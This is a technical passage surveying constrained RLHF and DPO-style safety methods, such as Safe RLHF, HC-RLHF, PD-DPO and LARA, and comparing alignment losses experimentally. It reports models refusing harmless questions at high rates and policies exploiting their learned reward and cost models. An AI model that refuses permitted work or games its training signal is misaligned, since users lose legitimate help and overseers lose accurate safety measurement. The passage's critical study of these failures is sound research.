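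A single limit for all prompts also requires costs to be comparable across prompts. The safety labels give all prompts a common zero, but they don't distinguish a rude joke from instructions for a weapon, and raters only compare answers to the same prompt. As a result, the more serious harm may not get the higher cost. Severity levels could supply the missing information, and the team added them in its June 2024 data release, according to project notes on Ecosyste.ms.

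### Errors in the cost model

The constraint limits the predicted cost, so it protects people only if the predictions stay accurate while the policy optimises against them. The cost model's accuracy on safety labels fell from 95.6% in the first round to 84.5% in the second, after the researchers added prompts designed to break the model. Collecting new labels in every round helps correct such errors. The researchers also compared checkpoints from each run, using a small human evaluation and separate scoring models, and picked one from before the policy began to exploit its reward and cost models. They did the same for the competing methods, so the comparison was fair, but needing this step means that the multiplier alone did not prevent overoptimisation.

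Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the loss itself is flawed. A prompt with k answers has k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels, so they expect the comparisons to outweigh the labels and push the costs of some safe answers above zero. This would be a problem if each label counted once, but the loss that Dai and colleagues give includes both labels in every pair, so there are two label terms for each comparison, however many answers there are. When all the answers to a prompt are safe and all but the most harmful have negative costs, the loss pushes that answer's cost below zero too.

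They also complain that the cost model reacts to alarming words. It gave an unsafe rating to a reply that told a novelist to call a locksmith instead of picking a lock. XSTest is a set of 450 prompts that mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. On Safe RLHF's answers to these prompts, the cost model's verdicts scored 0.07, while human verdicts scored 0.89.

Pandit and colleagues report that the cost model rated only 94 of 1,000 Safe RLHF answers as safe, which suggests a problem with the test as well as the model. Peng and colleagues used the released first-round cost model and report that it rated 91% of answers from a Safe RLHF model as safe. Different prompts could explain some of this gap. A mismatch in scale or threshold is also possible, because the example costs that Pandit and colleagues print lie between 0 and 1, while the original scores run from roughly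 −20 to 20. The locksmith example is a plausible kind of error, but these figures don't reliably show how common it is.

### Refusing harmless questions

One of the researchers' adversarial prompts asked for the advantages of restricting access to education. Beaver-v2 listed some, which the paper treats as a failure, while Beaver-v3 refused and argued for equal access. A student preparing for a debate might reasonably prefer the first answer. Controversial political topics are among the 14 categories of harm, so training on the labels encourages this kind of caution.

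Dai and colleagues do not report how often Beaver-v3 refuses harmless questions. When Liang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with several methods, the Safe RLHF model refused 21% of ordinary factual questions. Models trained with two DPO-based methods refused about 7% but were considerably less safe. The model from Liang and colleagues' own method, which combines separately trained DPO models, refused 10%. Human judges ranked its answers above a competitor's for helpfulness 78% of the time, compared with 32% for Safe RLHF. The harmlessness rates were close, at 52% for Liang and colleagues' method and 55% for Safe RLHF.

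They suspect that the policy learned to exploit the harmlessness score by being overly cautious. Their other results suggest that the constraint is not the main cause. Reward Soup, which trains separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness with PPO and averages their weights, has no constraint but still refused 19%. When they replaced DPO with PPO in their own method, its refusal rate rose from 10% to 70%. Strong optimisation against a learned safety score seems to produce refusals with or without a constraint.

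In principle the multiplier should counteract this, because it falls once the policy is safe enough. Dai and colleagues say that it worked this way in the third round, when training maintained harmlessness instead of increasing it. For Beaver-v1, the model from the first round, however, Liu and colleagues measured an average cost of −11.6, well below the training limit of 0. An optimal policy would have used that margin to be more helpful, but Beaver-v1's average reward was 0.39, compared with 1.78 for a fine-tuned Llama 2 model that had no safety training of this kind. The base models differ, so the lower reward may not be due to Safe RLHF alone.

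The update rule may be part of the reason, because it lowers λ more slowly as λ shrinks. With the first round's step size of 0.01 and an average cost 5 points below the limit, λ takes about 20 updates to fall from 1 to 0.5, but about 200 to fall from 0.1 to 0.05. Training can therefore keep trading helpfulness for extra safety long after the policy has met the limit.

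## Later constrained methods

Safe RLHF is slow to train, limits only the average of an estimated cost, and relies on the Bradley-Terry model for both of its scores. Most later proposals address only one of these weaknesses.

### Finding the multiplier before training

For any fixed λ, the best policy has a known formula: it is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp((r − λc)/τ). Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, use this formula to find the right λ before training the policy. Substituting it back into the Lagrangian leaves a function of λ alone, the dual function:

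D(λ) = τ E_x[log E_{y∼π_ref}[exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/τ)]] + λL

The right multiplier is the λ ≥ 0 that minimises D. The slope of D at any λ is the limit L minus the average cost of the best policy for that λ. Its curvature is the variance of the cost under that policy, averaged over prompts and divided by τ. A variance is never negative, so D is convex and a simple search finds the minimising λ. If this λ is above zero, the average cost there equals L.

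In the three-response example from the previous section, with a limit of 0, D is 1.31 at λ = 0, 1.16 at λ = 0.66, 1.20 at λ = 1 and 1.66 at λ = 2. The minimum is at λ = 0.66, the multiplier that Safe RLHF's updates approach.

D depends only on responses from the reference policy. Developers can sample and score those responses once, then reuse the scores to compute D for every λ. They then train a single policy on the reward r − λc. Huang and colleagues point out that the same approach works for several constraints at once and for the max-min objective over groups of raters.

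One later method constrains the policy to be safer than the reference policy by a chosen margin, instead of setting an absolute limit. Comparisons alone determine that difference, so the method needs no safety labels. However, if the reference policy is dangerous, the new policy can meet the margin and still be dangerous.

The method has two versions. MoCAN scores responses with learned reward and cost models, then uses the combined score to label pairs for DPO. PECAN instead takes its scores from the log-ratios of two DPO policies, one trained on helpfulness and the other on safety. It did slightly worse than MoCAN, which Huang and colleagues attribute mainly to inaccurate log-ratios.

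MoCAN was tested on Alpaca-7B with 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. For eight margins between −1.4 and 5.4, the safety gain predicted from these samples was close to the gain measured after training. The predictions and measurements used the same cost model, so their agreement confirms the calculation but doesn't show that people would find the answers safer. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, MoCAN gave a better trade-off between helpfulness and safety than the other methods compared, including the first Safe RLHF model.

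The calculation needs at least about 100 responses per prompt. With fewer, λ came out too high, especially for large margins, probably because a small sample contains few of the very safe answers that the new policy would favour.

Huang and colleagues also prove that small errors in the learned models cause only proportionally small losses in reward and safety. But the theorem measures those errors on the reference policy's responses, so an error on a rare response hardly counts, even though it can matter a great deal if training makes that response common. The theorem also assumes that the truly best policy meets the limit according to the learned cost model. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* points out that this assumption is hard to verify.

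### Constrained DPO and SafeDPO

Constrained DPO, the method that Liu and colleagues introduced, replaces PPO with DPO but still alternates between the policy and λ. It repeats three steps:

1. Relabel each pair in the dataset, drawing the winner with a probability of σ applied to the difference in r − λc.
2. Train a policy on the new labels with DPO.
3. Estimate the policy's average cost from samples, then raise λ if the cost is above the limit and lower it otherwise.

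Every new λ requires another round of training, which one-shot dualisation avoids. Huang and colleagues add that the update doesn't stop λ from going below zero, at which point the objective would reward harm.

Liu and colleagues compared models based on Llama-2-7B on 2,000 prompts, with five answers to each. Ordinary DPO had an average reward of 6.16 and an average cost of 12.45. Constrained DPO scored 2.90 and −9.47 with λ = 1, and 4.26 and −0.58 with λ = 0.4. Liu and colleagues consider λ = 0.4 the best setting because it has the higher reward and still keeps the average cost below the limit of 0. Meeting this average limit is weak evidence of safety here, because individual costs varied so much that, if they were roughly normally distributed, nearly half of the answers would have had a positive cost.

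SafeDPO (Kim et al., 2025) also changes the preference data and then trains with a DPO-style loss, without reinforcement learning. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* tested SafeDPO on Llama-3 8B. The average cost fell from −0.9 to −13.0, and the average reward rose from −5.3 to 1.1.

### A statistical test of the limit

A policy's measured average cost can fall below the limit by luck. The method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, HC-RLHF, guards against this with a test on prompts that it sets aside before training. The trained policy answers these m prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and the test computes an upper bound on the average cost:

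U = average score + t × s/√m

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores, and t is a value from Student's t distribution that depends on δ, the accepted risk of error. If U is at or below the limit, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and developers might go back to the previous model.

With 4,000 prompts, a standard deviation of 10 and δ = 10%, t is 1.28 and the safety margin is 0.20. If the limit is 0, a policy with a measured average cost of −0.3 passes and one with −0.1 fails. To make a pass more likely, training uses a pessimistic constraint that adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost.

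The guarantee is that the algorithm has a probability of at most δ of returning a policy whose average cost exceeds the limit. This assumes that the sample average is close to normally distributed, which is reasonable for thousands of prompts, and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Users who rephrase requests to get around the model's training break the second assumption. The guarantee also covers only one test, so a team that kept retraining until a policy passed on the same prompts would lose it.

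The cost in this guarantee is the learned model's score. If the model rates dangerous answers as harmless, testing more prompts makes the estimate of that score more precise but doesn't correct the error. HC-RLHF also trains its cost model on comparisons alone, without the safety labels that fix the zero point in Safe RLHF, so a limit of 0 doesn't correspond to any human judgment about which answers are safe.

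In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B and δ = 10%, the algorithm never returned a policy that exceeded the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 straight successes would happen only 4% of the time. But every policy passed the test, so the trials don't show how well the test rejects policies that exceed the limit. In another experiment, with Llama-3.2-3B and one run per setting, ordinary Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five.

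GPT-4 also rated HC-RLHF's answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's on 55 of 100 prompts and less helpful on 30. A stricter constraint should not improve the best achievable trade-off between reward and the KL penalty, so the Safe RLHF baseline was probably some way from its optimum.

### Limits on the whole distribution

HC-RLHF still limits average cost, so very safe answers can offset harmful ones. A dominance constraint prevents this by restricting the whole distribution of costs. In its standard form, it requires that the policy's answers exceed each cost level no more often than a benchmark's do. Suppose a policy's answers have costs of −10 and 5, equally often, and the benchmark's have costs of −1 and 0, also equally often. The policy has the lower average but fails the constraint, because half of its answers have costs above 0 and none of the benchmark's do.

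*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes RAD (2026), a method of this kind that enforces dominance using optimal transport, a mathematical way of comparing distributions. A dominance constraint rules out offsetting, but it protects no better than a limit on the average against answers that the cost model scores wrongly.

### A fixed penalty

Certifiable Safe RLHF, which Pandit and colleagues proposed, stops adjusting λ altogether. It maximises

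E[r] − λ max(E[c] − L, 0)

along with the usual KL penalty. The penalty applies only when the average cost is over the limit, so the policy gains nothing from being safer than required. This makes the choice of λ much easier. With an ordinary weighted sum, r − λc, the three-response example needs a λ of 0.66 to hit the limit exactly. With the rectified penalty, any larger λ gives the same policy, because the penalty then outweighs whatever the policy could gain by going over the limit.

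Pandit and colleagues prove a looser result that doesn't require knowing the right multiplier. If rewards are at most R_max and λ ≥ R_max/ε, the best policy under the penalty exceeds the limit by at most ε and has at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit. A policy that exceeded the limit by more than ε would have a penalised score below R_max − λε, which is at most 0. A policy within the limit incurs no penalty and scores at least 0, so it would be better.

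The last step requires nonnegative rewards, but the theorem allows rewards as low as −R_max. To cover that range, the argument needs a λ twice as large. The theorem also concerns the exact optimum, which PPO may not reach. The experiments used a moderate λ instead of calculating one from the formula.

Like HC-RLHF's guarantee, this certificate covers only the average predicted cost, but the cost is more meaningful. Pandit and colleagues train a classifier on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe and use its predicted probability that an answer is unsafe as the cost. Because this probability lies between 0 and 1, one extremely safe answer cannot offset several harmful ones, as it can when costs are log-odds.

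Their human evaluation shows roughly how much the certificate misses. The classifier rated 898 of the trained policy's answers to 1,000 prompts as safe, but human experts judged 56 of those (about 6%) unsafe. On XSTest, the classifier gave Safe RLHF's answers a score of 0.91, close to the score from human verdicts.

In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, Certifiable Safe RLHF beat Safe RLHF 54% of the time on helpfulness and 59% on harmlessness, counting ties as half. On 120 new jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers, Certifiable Safe RLHF gave 106 answers rated safe and Safe RLHF gave 22. This result is less convincing because the classifier used to train the policy also rated these answers. Pandit and colleagues changed the cost model and the objective together, so they cannot tell how much the fixed penalty contributed. When they set λ to 30, all the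 answers they plotted fell in the safe region, but many borderline ones became much less helpful.

### Primal-dual DPO

The next method, PD-DPO, needs no separate cost model. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* derives it by using DPO's main trick twice. First, ordinary DPO on the helpfulness comparisons produces a policy π_r, which satisfies

τ log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y)) = r(y) + constant

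The best policy for a given λ satisfies the same equation with r − λc in place of r. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

λc(y) = τ log(π_r(y)/π(y)) + constant

The log-ratio of the two policies therefore acts as a cost model. Substituting it into the Bradley-Terry loss for harm comparisons, with y_s as the safer answer and y_h as the more harmful one, gives

−log σ((τ/λ)[log(π(y_s)/π_r(y_s)) − log(π(y_h)/π_r(y_h))])

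This is ordinary DPO on the harm comparisons, with the safer answer as the winner, the helpful policy as the reference and a penalty strength of τ/λ. In the three-response example, training this way with λ = 0.66 gives the same policy as Safe RLHF. An earlier method, SACPO, also uses the helpful policy as its reference, but its theory assumes that developers already know the right λ.

PD-DPO adjusts λ between rounds of training. It estimates the current policy's average cost from safety labels on the reference policy's answers, giving more weight to answers that the current policy produces more often. In theory, each answer needs many labels, because the share of raters who call it unsafe determines its cost. In practice, the researchers used a fixed set of 1,024 labelled examples, and adjusting λ took less than an hour of extra training.

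The theorem bounds both the loss in the objective and the excess cost, and both bounds shrink as the number of rounds, labels and comparisons grows. Unlike HC-RLHF's guarantee, this one accounts for errors in learning about harm from limited data. But it assumes that a true cost exists and that harm comparisons and safety labels both follow the Bradley-Terry curve. The "true" cost therefore excludes any kind of harm that raters consistently overlook.

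The theorem also requires that some policy fall strictly below the limit, that developers know an upper bound on λ, and that the data cover the answers the policies produce. The coverage condition is the most demanding. One term in the bound grows with the largest ratio of π to π_ref, which the theory caps at exp((2R + 4ρC)/τ), where R and C bound the rewards and costs and ρ relates to the bound on λ. If R, C and ρ all equal 1 and τ = 0.1, the cap is about 10²⁶. Other terms grow with the number of possible prompts and responses, which is enormous for text. The theorem shows which errors matter, but it can't certify a real language model.

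An online version removes the dependence on existing data by collecting new comparisons and favouring responses that the data rarely cover. The researchers tested it only in a simulation with 30 prompts and 10 possible responses.

### Primal-dual IPO

PD-IPO extends the approach to preferences that don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. It replaces the reward with an average win rate, as IPO does, and the cost with a similar rate for harm. Let a_r(y) be the probability that raters find y more helpful than a random answer from the reference policy, and a_c(y) the probability that they find it more harmful. PD-IPO maximises

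E[a_r(y)] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[a_c(y)] ≤ κ

Again, the first stage trains a helpful policy π_r, this time with IPO. With h_π(y, y') as IPO's measure of how far policy π has shifted the odds towards y, the second stage minimises the average of

(h_{π_r}(y, y') − h_π(y, y') − (λ/τ)[a_c(y) − a_c(y')])²

The loss is zero when the final policy matches the helpful policy except for a shift away from answers that raters find more harmful. As in PD-DPO, the method adjusts λ between rounds.

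PD-IPO's guarantee does not assume the Bradley-Terry model, but it requires repeated comparisons for every possible response. It also has its own coverage term, which is at most exp((1 + 2ρ)/τ), or about 10¹³ for ρ = 1 and τ = 0.1.

The table shows average scores from the first-round Safe RLHF reward and cost models. Safety is the cost with its sign reversed, so higher is better in every column.

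| | Llama-3 8B, safety | Llama-3 8B, helpfulness | Qwen2.5 7B, safety | Qwen2.5 7B, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 0.9 | −5.3 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| PECAN (λ = 3.2) | 0.5 | −5.0 | 3.5 | −0.3 |
| SafeDPO | 13.0 | 1.1 | 8.1 | 0.8 |
| SACPO | −0.2 | −1.4 | 6.8 | 2.3 |
| PD-DPO (λ = 3) | 13.6 | 2.6 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| PD-IPO (λ = 0.75) | 16.1 | 6.2 | 17.1 | 3.2 |

PD-IPO's lead is large, but it may not come from dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption. The researchers estimated each sampled response's win rates by comparing it with many others, which gives far more information than one vote per pair. PD-DPO and PD-IPO also used fixed multipliers here, so this experiment tested their losses but not their ability to meet a limit. PECAN did poorly partly because the researchers reused the λ that had worked best in its original experiments instead of calculating one for each new model.

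### What a limit means without a scalar cost

PD-IPO limits harm relative to the reference policy. Compared with itself, the reference policy would be more harmful exactly half the time, counting ties as half, so κ = 0.5 requires the trained policy to be no more harmful than the reference on average. How safe a policy must be to meet a lower κ depends on how safe the reference already is.

Suppose raters always find an unsafe answer more harmful than a safe one and split evenly otherwise. If a share u of the policy's answers and a share u_ref of the reference's are unsafe, then

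E[a_c] = 1/2 + (u − u_ref)/2

With κ = 0.45, the policy's unsafe rate must therefore be at least 10 percentage points below the reference's. If half of the reference's answers are unsafe, the policy can give unsafe answers up to 40% of the time. If only 2% of the reference's answers are unsafe, no policy can meet the limit, because even a perfectly safe one scores 0.49.

Win rates, like Safe RLHF's labels, can fail to show how serious a harm is. Against a mostly harmless reference, minor and serious harms would both have an a_c close to 1. The ranking also depends on the responses used for comparison, as it does with IPO.

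Developers who want an absolute limit without assuming a scalar cost could instead restrict the share of answers that raters label unsafe. Raters label each answer on its own, so this limit doesn't require comparisons between answers or a Bradley-Terry model. The classifier in Certifiable Safe RLHF estimates this share, although the method's objective still uses a Bradley-Terry reward for helpfulness.

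Bi-factorial preference optimisation also builds on IPO but combines helpfulness and safety into a single supervised loss. According to *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, the method has no guarantee on how far the resulting policy might exceed a limit.

### Constraints during text generation

Developers can also apply a constraint without retraining the model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* introduces LARA, which minimises the same dual function as one-shot dualisation, using a small set of prompts and sampled answers. LARA then uses r − λc to guide generation, either by picking the best of N complete answers or by adjusting the probability of each next token. Picking among complete answers worked better and performed nearly as well as methods that fine-tune the model.

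λ is exact for a sampler that draws complete answers in proportion to π_ref exp((r − λc)/τ), but not for best-of-N, which always picks the top score. The paper treats λ as exact for methods that sample complete answers, including best-of-N, and presents the token-level version as a heuristic. In the three-response example, at the calibrated λ of 0.66, the harmful answer A scores 1.34 and the cautious answer B scores 1.33, so best-of-N picks A whenever it is among the candidates. With four candidates this happens 80% of the time, and the average cost is 0.70, above the limit of 0.

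Pandit and colleagues use their rectified penalty for best-of-N instead, scoring each candidate by r − λ max(c − L, 0). With λ = 30, A scores −28 and B scores 1, so B, the cautious answer, is chosen. The guarantee applies to each answer separately. If at least one candidate is within the limit and λ is large enough, the chosen answer exceeds the limit by at most ε. With 10 candidates, more than 90% of the chosen answers were safe, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF. But the guarantee again concerns the predicted cost, and a larger N makes it more likely that the candidates include a harmful answer that the cost model rates as safe.

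## How the objectives compare in experiments

The table lists what each objective assumes about raters, what feedback it needs, and what an ideally trained policy produces when the KL penalty is small.

| Objective | How raters choose | Assumes transitivity | Noise | Differences between raters | Feedback | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, DPO | By differences in one score | Yes | Logistic | Pooled | Pairs | Top of a ranking |
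| IPO | No model of choice | No | No fixed form | Pooled | Pairs drawn from one distribution | Top of a ranking by average win rate |
| Nash learning, SPPO, INPO | No model of choice | No | No fixed form | Pooled | Pairs, usually on fresh responses | Condorcet winner, or a mixture |
| Preference embeddings | By several qualities that can conflict | No | Logistic | Pooled | Pairs | Depends on the training method; can be a mixture |
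| KTO | By gains and losses from a reference point | Yes | No explicit model | Pooled | Good or bad labels | Whatever a majority approves of |
| Regret-based methods | By the quality of decisions | Yes | Logistic | Pooled | Pairs of action sequences | Top of a ranking |
| Robust DPO | By differences in one score | Yes | Logistic, plus random flips at a known rate | Pooled | Pairs | Top of a ranking |
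| Sigmoid and ramp losses | Higher scores win more often | Yes | Random flips at an unknown rate | Pooled | Pairs | Top of a ranking |
| EM-DPO, max-min | By score differences within each group | Within groups | Logistic | Several types | Several votes per rater | One policy per type, or a compromise |
| Safe RLHF | By score differences, separately for help and harm | Yes, for each score | Logistic | Pooled | Two sets of pairs, plus safety labels | Top of a ranking by r − λc, or a mixture that just meets the limit |
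| PD-IPO | No model of choice | No | No fixed form | Pooled | Repeated comparisons for help and harm | As for Safe RLHF, with win rates as scores |

In controlled experiments, objectives with quite different assumptions about human raters often score about the same. Tuning, model size and data usually affect the results more than the choice of objective does.

### Eight losses with equal tuning

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) made the most careful comparison of losses on fixed data in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on example conversations and then trained it on UltraFeedback's pairs with each of eight losses. For every loss, they ran the same search over at least six values of β and four learning rates. The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard, which have margins of error of about 2 points.

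| Loss | Type | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | Pairwise | 21.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 20.9% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 19.1% |
| DPO | Pairwise | 19.0% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 17.3% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 15.2% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 15.1% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 13.5% |

DPO and IPO tied, although IPO drops the logistic model of choice. The clearest difference was between pairwise losses, which depend only on the gap between the winner's and loser's scores, and pointwise losses, which raise the winner's score and lower the loser's separately. The pairwise losses averaged 20.1% and the pointwise ones 15.3%. All four pairwise losses did better than all four pointwise ones, which would happen only once in 70 times if the eight losses were divided into the two groups at random. The same separation appeared with Mistral 7B.

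Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity on raising or lowering all the scores for a prompt together, which doesn't change their order. This explanation doesn't depend on how raters choose. KTO also scores responses one at a time, so it might have the same disadvantage, but the study didn't include it.

### Comparisons that include KTO

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) gave 17 algorithms the same tuning budget in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, trying three values for each of three settings. They used Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and two older datasets, one of Reddit summaries and one of helpful and harmless dialogue. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model then compared each trained model with its starting point on 200 prompts.

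| | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

With 200 prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points, not counting mistakes by the judge, which was about 70% accurate. The gap between DPO and IPO on dialogue is too large to be due to chance alone, but it disappears on summaries. One possible cause is the learning rate selected for IPO on dialogue, which was ten times DPO's. The DPO version also collected new preferences during training, so the comparison did not test the loss alone.

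Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on school mathematics problems. The table gives GSM8K accuracy for two of those sizes and includes supervised fine-tuning on correct answers for comparison.

| | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% |
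| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

The ranking almost reverses between the 1.5B and 7B models. The 1.5B results are averages of three runs, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.8 points. The 7B results give no usable estimate of variation between runs, because a software bug fed in the data in the same order regardless of the random seed. Formatting also explains part of the reversal. At 7B, SimPO's answers fit the required format especially well, while supervised fine-tuning lost 3.9 points because some correct answers were in the wrong format.

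Li also ran DPO and 19 variants five times each with 1.5B-parameter models, and no variant beat DPO by a statistically significant margin. SPPO's loss scored 2.8 points higher than DPO, IPO 2.6 and KTO 0.7. Li concludes that changing the loss improves scores by only about one point. The experiment can't support so precise a figure, because with five runs per method, a typical standard deviation of 2 points and a correction for 19 tests, a gap must be about 5 points to be significant.

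The settings weren't equivalent either. Li used β = 0.1 for both DPO and IPO, but when raters are almost evenly split, IPO needs a β about four times smaller to move the policy as far as DPO does. SimPO, the only variant significantly worse than DPO, was run with β = 0.1 and a target margin of 0.5. To reach that margin, the preferred response's tokens would have to be on average 148 times as likely as the rejected response's, which is hardly achievable.

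The training pairs came from the model's own answers to problems with known solutions, so they contained no human preferences for any objective to model.

### Nash methods without cycles

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two Nash methods, INPO and the paper's own DENPO, with XPO, a version of online DPO that encourages the policy to try new responses. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds of 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts each and repeated every run three times. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 47.1% for XPO, 53.7% for INPO and 58.3% for DENPO, with standard deviations of 1.5, 0.4 and 1.0.

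These gains are substantial, but they can't come from handling cyclic preferences, because a scalar reward model labelled all the training pairs and so gave the responses to each prompt a single ranking. The researchers also tried four step sizes for INPO and DENPO but report only one configuration of XPO, and XPO drew half of its candidate responses from the reference model. Either of these differences could have contributed to the gap. A Nash method can evidently train a model well even when its weaker assumption about preferences makes no difference.

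A method's name can also be misleading. In theory, the policies in Direct Nash Optimization converge on average to the Nash equilibrium, but *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) points out that the practical version uses the same loss as DPO, repeated in rounds. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) writes Nash-MD and online IPO as the same kind of IPO gradient step, with different choices of where the responses and opponents come from. Experiments that compare such methods are therefore largely comparing sampling schemes.

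None of these studies includes a constrained method. The closest comparison is the one between PD-DPO, PD-IPO, SafeDPO and SACPO in the previous section. A single win rate would be a poor way to compare these methods with DPO, because they are designed to give up some helpfulness for safety.

### Models that rank pairs in the wrong order

In 2024, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* reported that popular chat models often gave the rejected answer in a pair a higher probability than the preferred one. On validation pairs from AlpacaFarm, a dataset with several votes per pair, four models of about 7 billion parameters ranked only 40% to 42% of pairs correctly. Dividing each answer's log-probability by its length raised this to 53% or 54%. The paper also found that DPO rarely corrected wrong rankings, even on the pairs used for training.

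If a share α of raters prefer the winner, perfect training would multiply the reference model's odds for the winner by (α/(1 − α))^(1/β). For α = 73% and β = 0.1, this factor is about 21,000, so perfect training would correct the ranking unless the reference model favoured the loser by more than that. For most of the models, perfect training would have given an accuracy of 97% or higher at the median β, so the actual training fell far short of its own objective.

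Low ranking accuracy is less alarming than it sounds, though. A longer answer has a lower total probability because it has more tokens, and preferred answers are usually longer. If each token has a log-probability of −0.5, 20 extra tokens make an answer 22,000 times less likely, enough to cancel the whole correction in the example. DPO also trains the change in probability from the reference model, which can favour the preferred answer even when the final probabilities don't. The paper includes a warning against using ranking accuracy to measure quality, since it rose with the win rate early in training but moved in the opposite direction once the policy was far from the reference.

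Later work found that DPO can also rank responses wrongly when some pairs are compared much more often than others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives three responses true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and uses a policy with one adjustable parameter that can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. With ten comparisons per pair, DPO correctly ranks the second response first. With 50 comparisons between the first and third responses and five for each other pair, the first response's many wins outweigh the other comparisons. DPO then produces the best response only 21% of the time, and the average reward falls from 1 before training to 0.895. IPO makes the same mistake less severely, with an average reward of 0.969.

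The raters in this example follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and a fully flexible policy would learn the right order from either dataset. The failure therefore comes from the policy's limited capacity, and a better model of raters would not fix it. Real language models are far more flexible than this policy, but they also share parameters between responses.

### What else changes the results

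Several features of an experiment can change a score, or the order of two methods, by more than the choice of objective does.

| Change | Effect | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning β on summaries | ASFT gains 43.4 points and ORPO 7.0; DPO and IPO differ by 0.2 | Gorbatovski and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning in a separate stage before ORPO | AlpacaEval 2 win rate rises from 14.8% to 24.1% | Gorbatovski and colleagues |
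| Making INPO's step size eight times larger and its KL weight four times smaller | Win rate falls from 53.7% to 30.2% | Nan and colleagues |
| Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge | DENPO's lead over INPO shrinks from 4.6 to 2.1 points | Nan and colleagues |
| Correcting for answer length | ORPO moves from 2.2 points behind DPO to 0.7 ahead | Gorbatovski and colleagues |
| Online reinforcement learning instead of fixed pairs, at 1.5B | 8.9 points above DPO; DPO, IPO and KTO lie within 3.2 | Li |
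| Increasing the model from 1.5B to 7B | DPO moves from 3.2 points behind IPO to 2.5 ahead | Li |

Unequal tuning is probably the most serious problem, because authors usually know their own method best. The Bradley-Terry baseline in the work on preference embeddings gained five points when it was retrained, which removed most of GPM's lead at that model size. Hu and colleagues also point out that KTO and SimPO each have an extra setting to tune, which gives more chances to find a good result.

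Correcting for length also affects the results for newer objectives. GPM's policies beat their Bradley-Terry counterparts on raw win rates but mostly lost on length-controlled ones. Neither win rate is automatically the right measure, since a longer answer can contain more useful information, but an advantage that depends on length is weak evidence that an objective models preferences better.

Judges can share biases with the training signal. In the largest run of Direct Nash Optimization, a 7-billion-parameter model reached a 33% length-controlled win rate against GPT-4-Turbo. According to *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), GPT-4-Turbo had also labelled the training pairs and supplied the model answers. A policy can do well in such a test by learning GPT-4-Turbo's preferences. The 2026 paper instead tested the method with GPT-4o and open-weight models as annotators.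 In the SPPO experiments, switching the judge to the preference model used in training put IPO ahead of SPPO.

Differences in data also complicate the comparison, since many Nash methods generate new responses by design while DPO and IPO papers often use a fixed dataset. Raheja and Pochhi describe a theoretical reason to expect online methods to do better. Methods that learn from fixed pairs need data covering everything the policy might produce, whereas online reinforcement learning only needs coverage of what the best policy produces. But fresh data is not always enough. Nan and colleagues prove that INPO can need exponentially many comparisons as the KL penalty weakens, because it only learns about responses it already tends to give. With Li's smallest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, online reinforcement learning scored slightly below DPO despite costing 46 times as much.

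Small models and unsuitable benchmarks can hide differences between objectives as well as create them. Gorbatovski and colleagues found no clear separation between losses with a 3B model on UltraFeedback. On summaries, seven of the eight losses produced win rates between 90% and 93%, and the margin of error with 500 test posts is about 2.5 points, so that benchmark is too easy to distinguish them. MATH, a harder set of competition problems, was too difficult for Li's 1.5B models. All five methods scored between 26.5% and 27.0%, presumably because training on school problems had taught the models little that was useful there.

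### Planting the violation in the data

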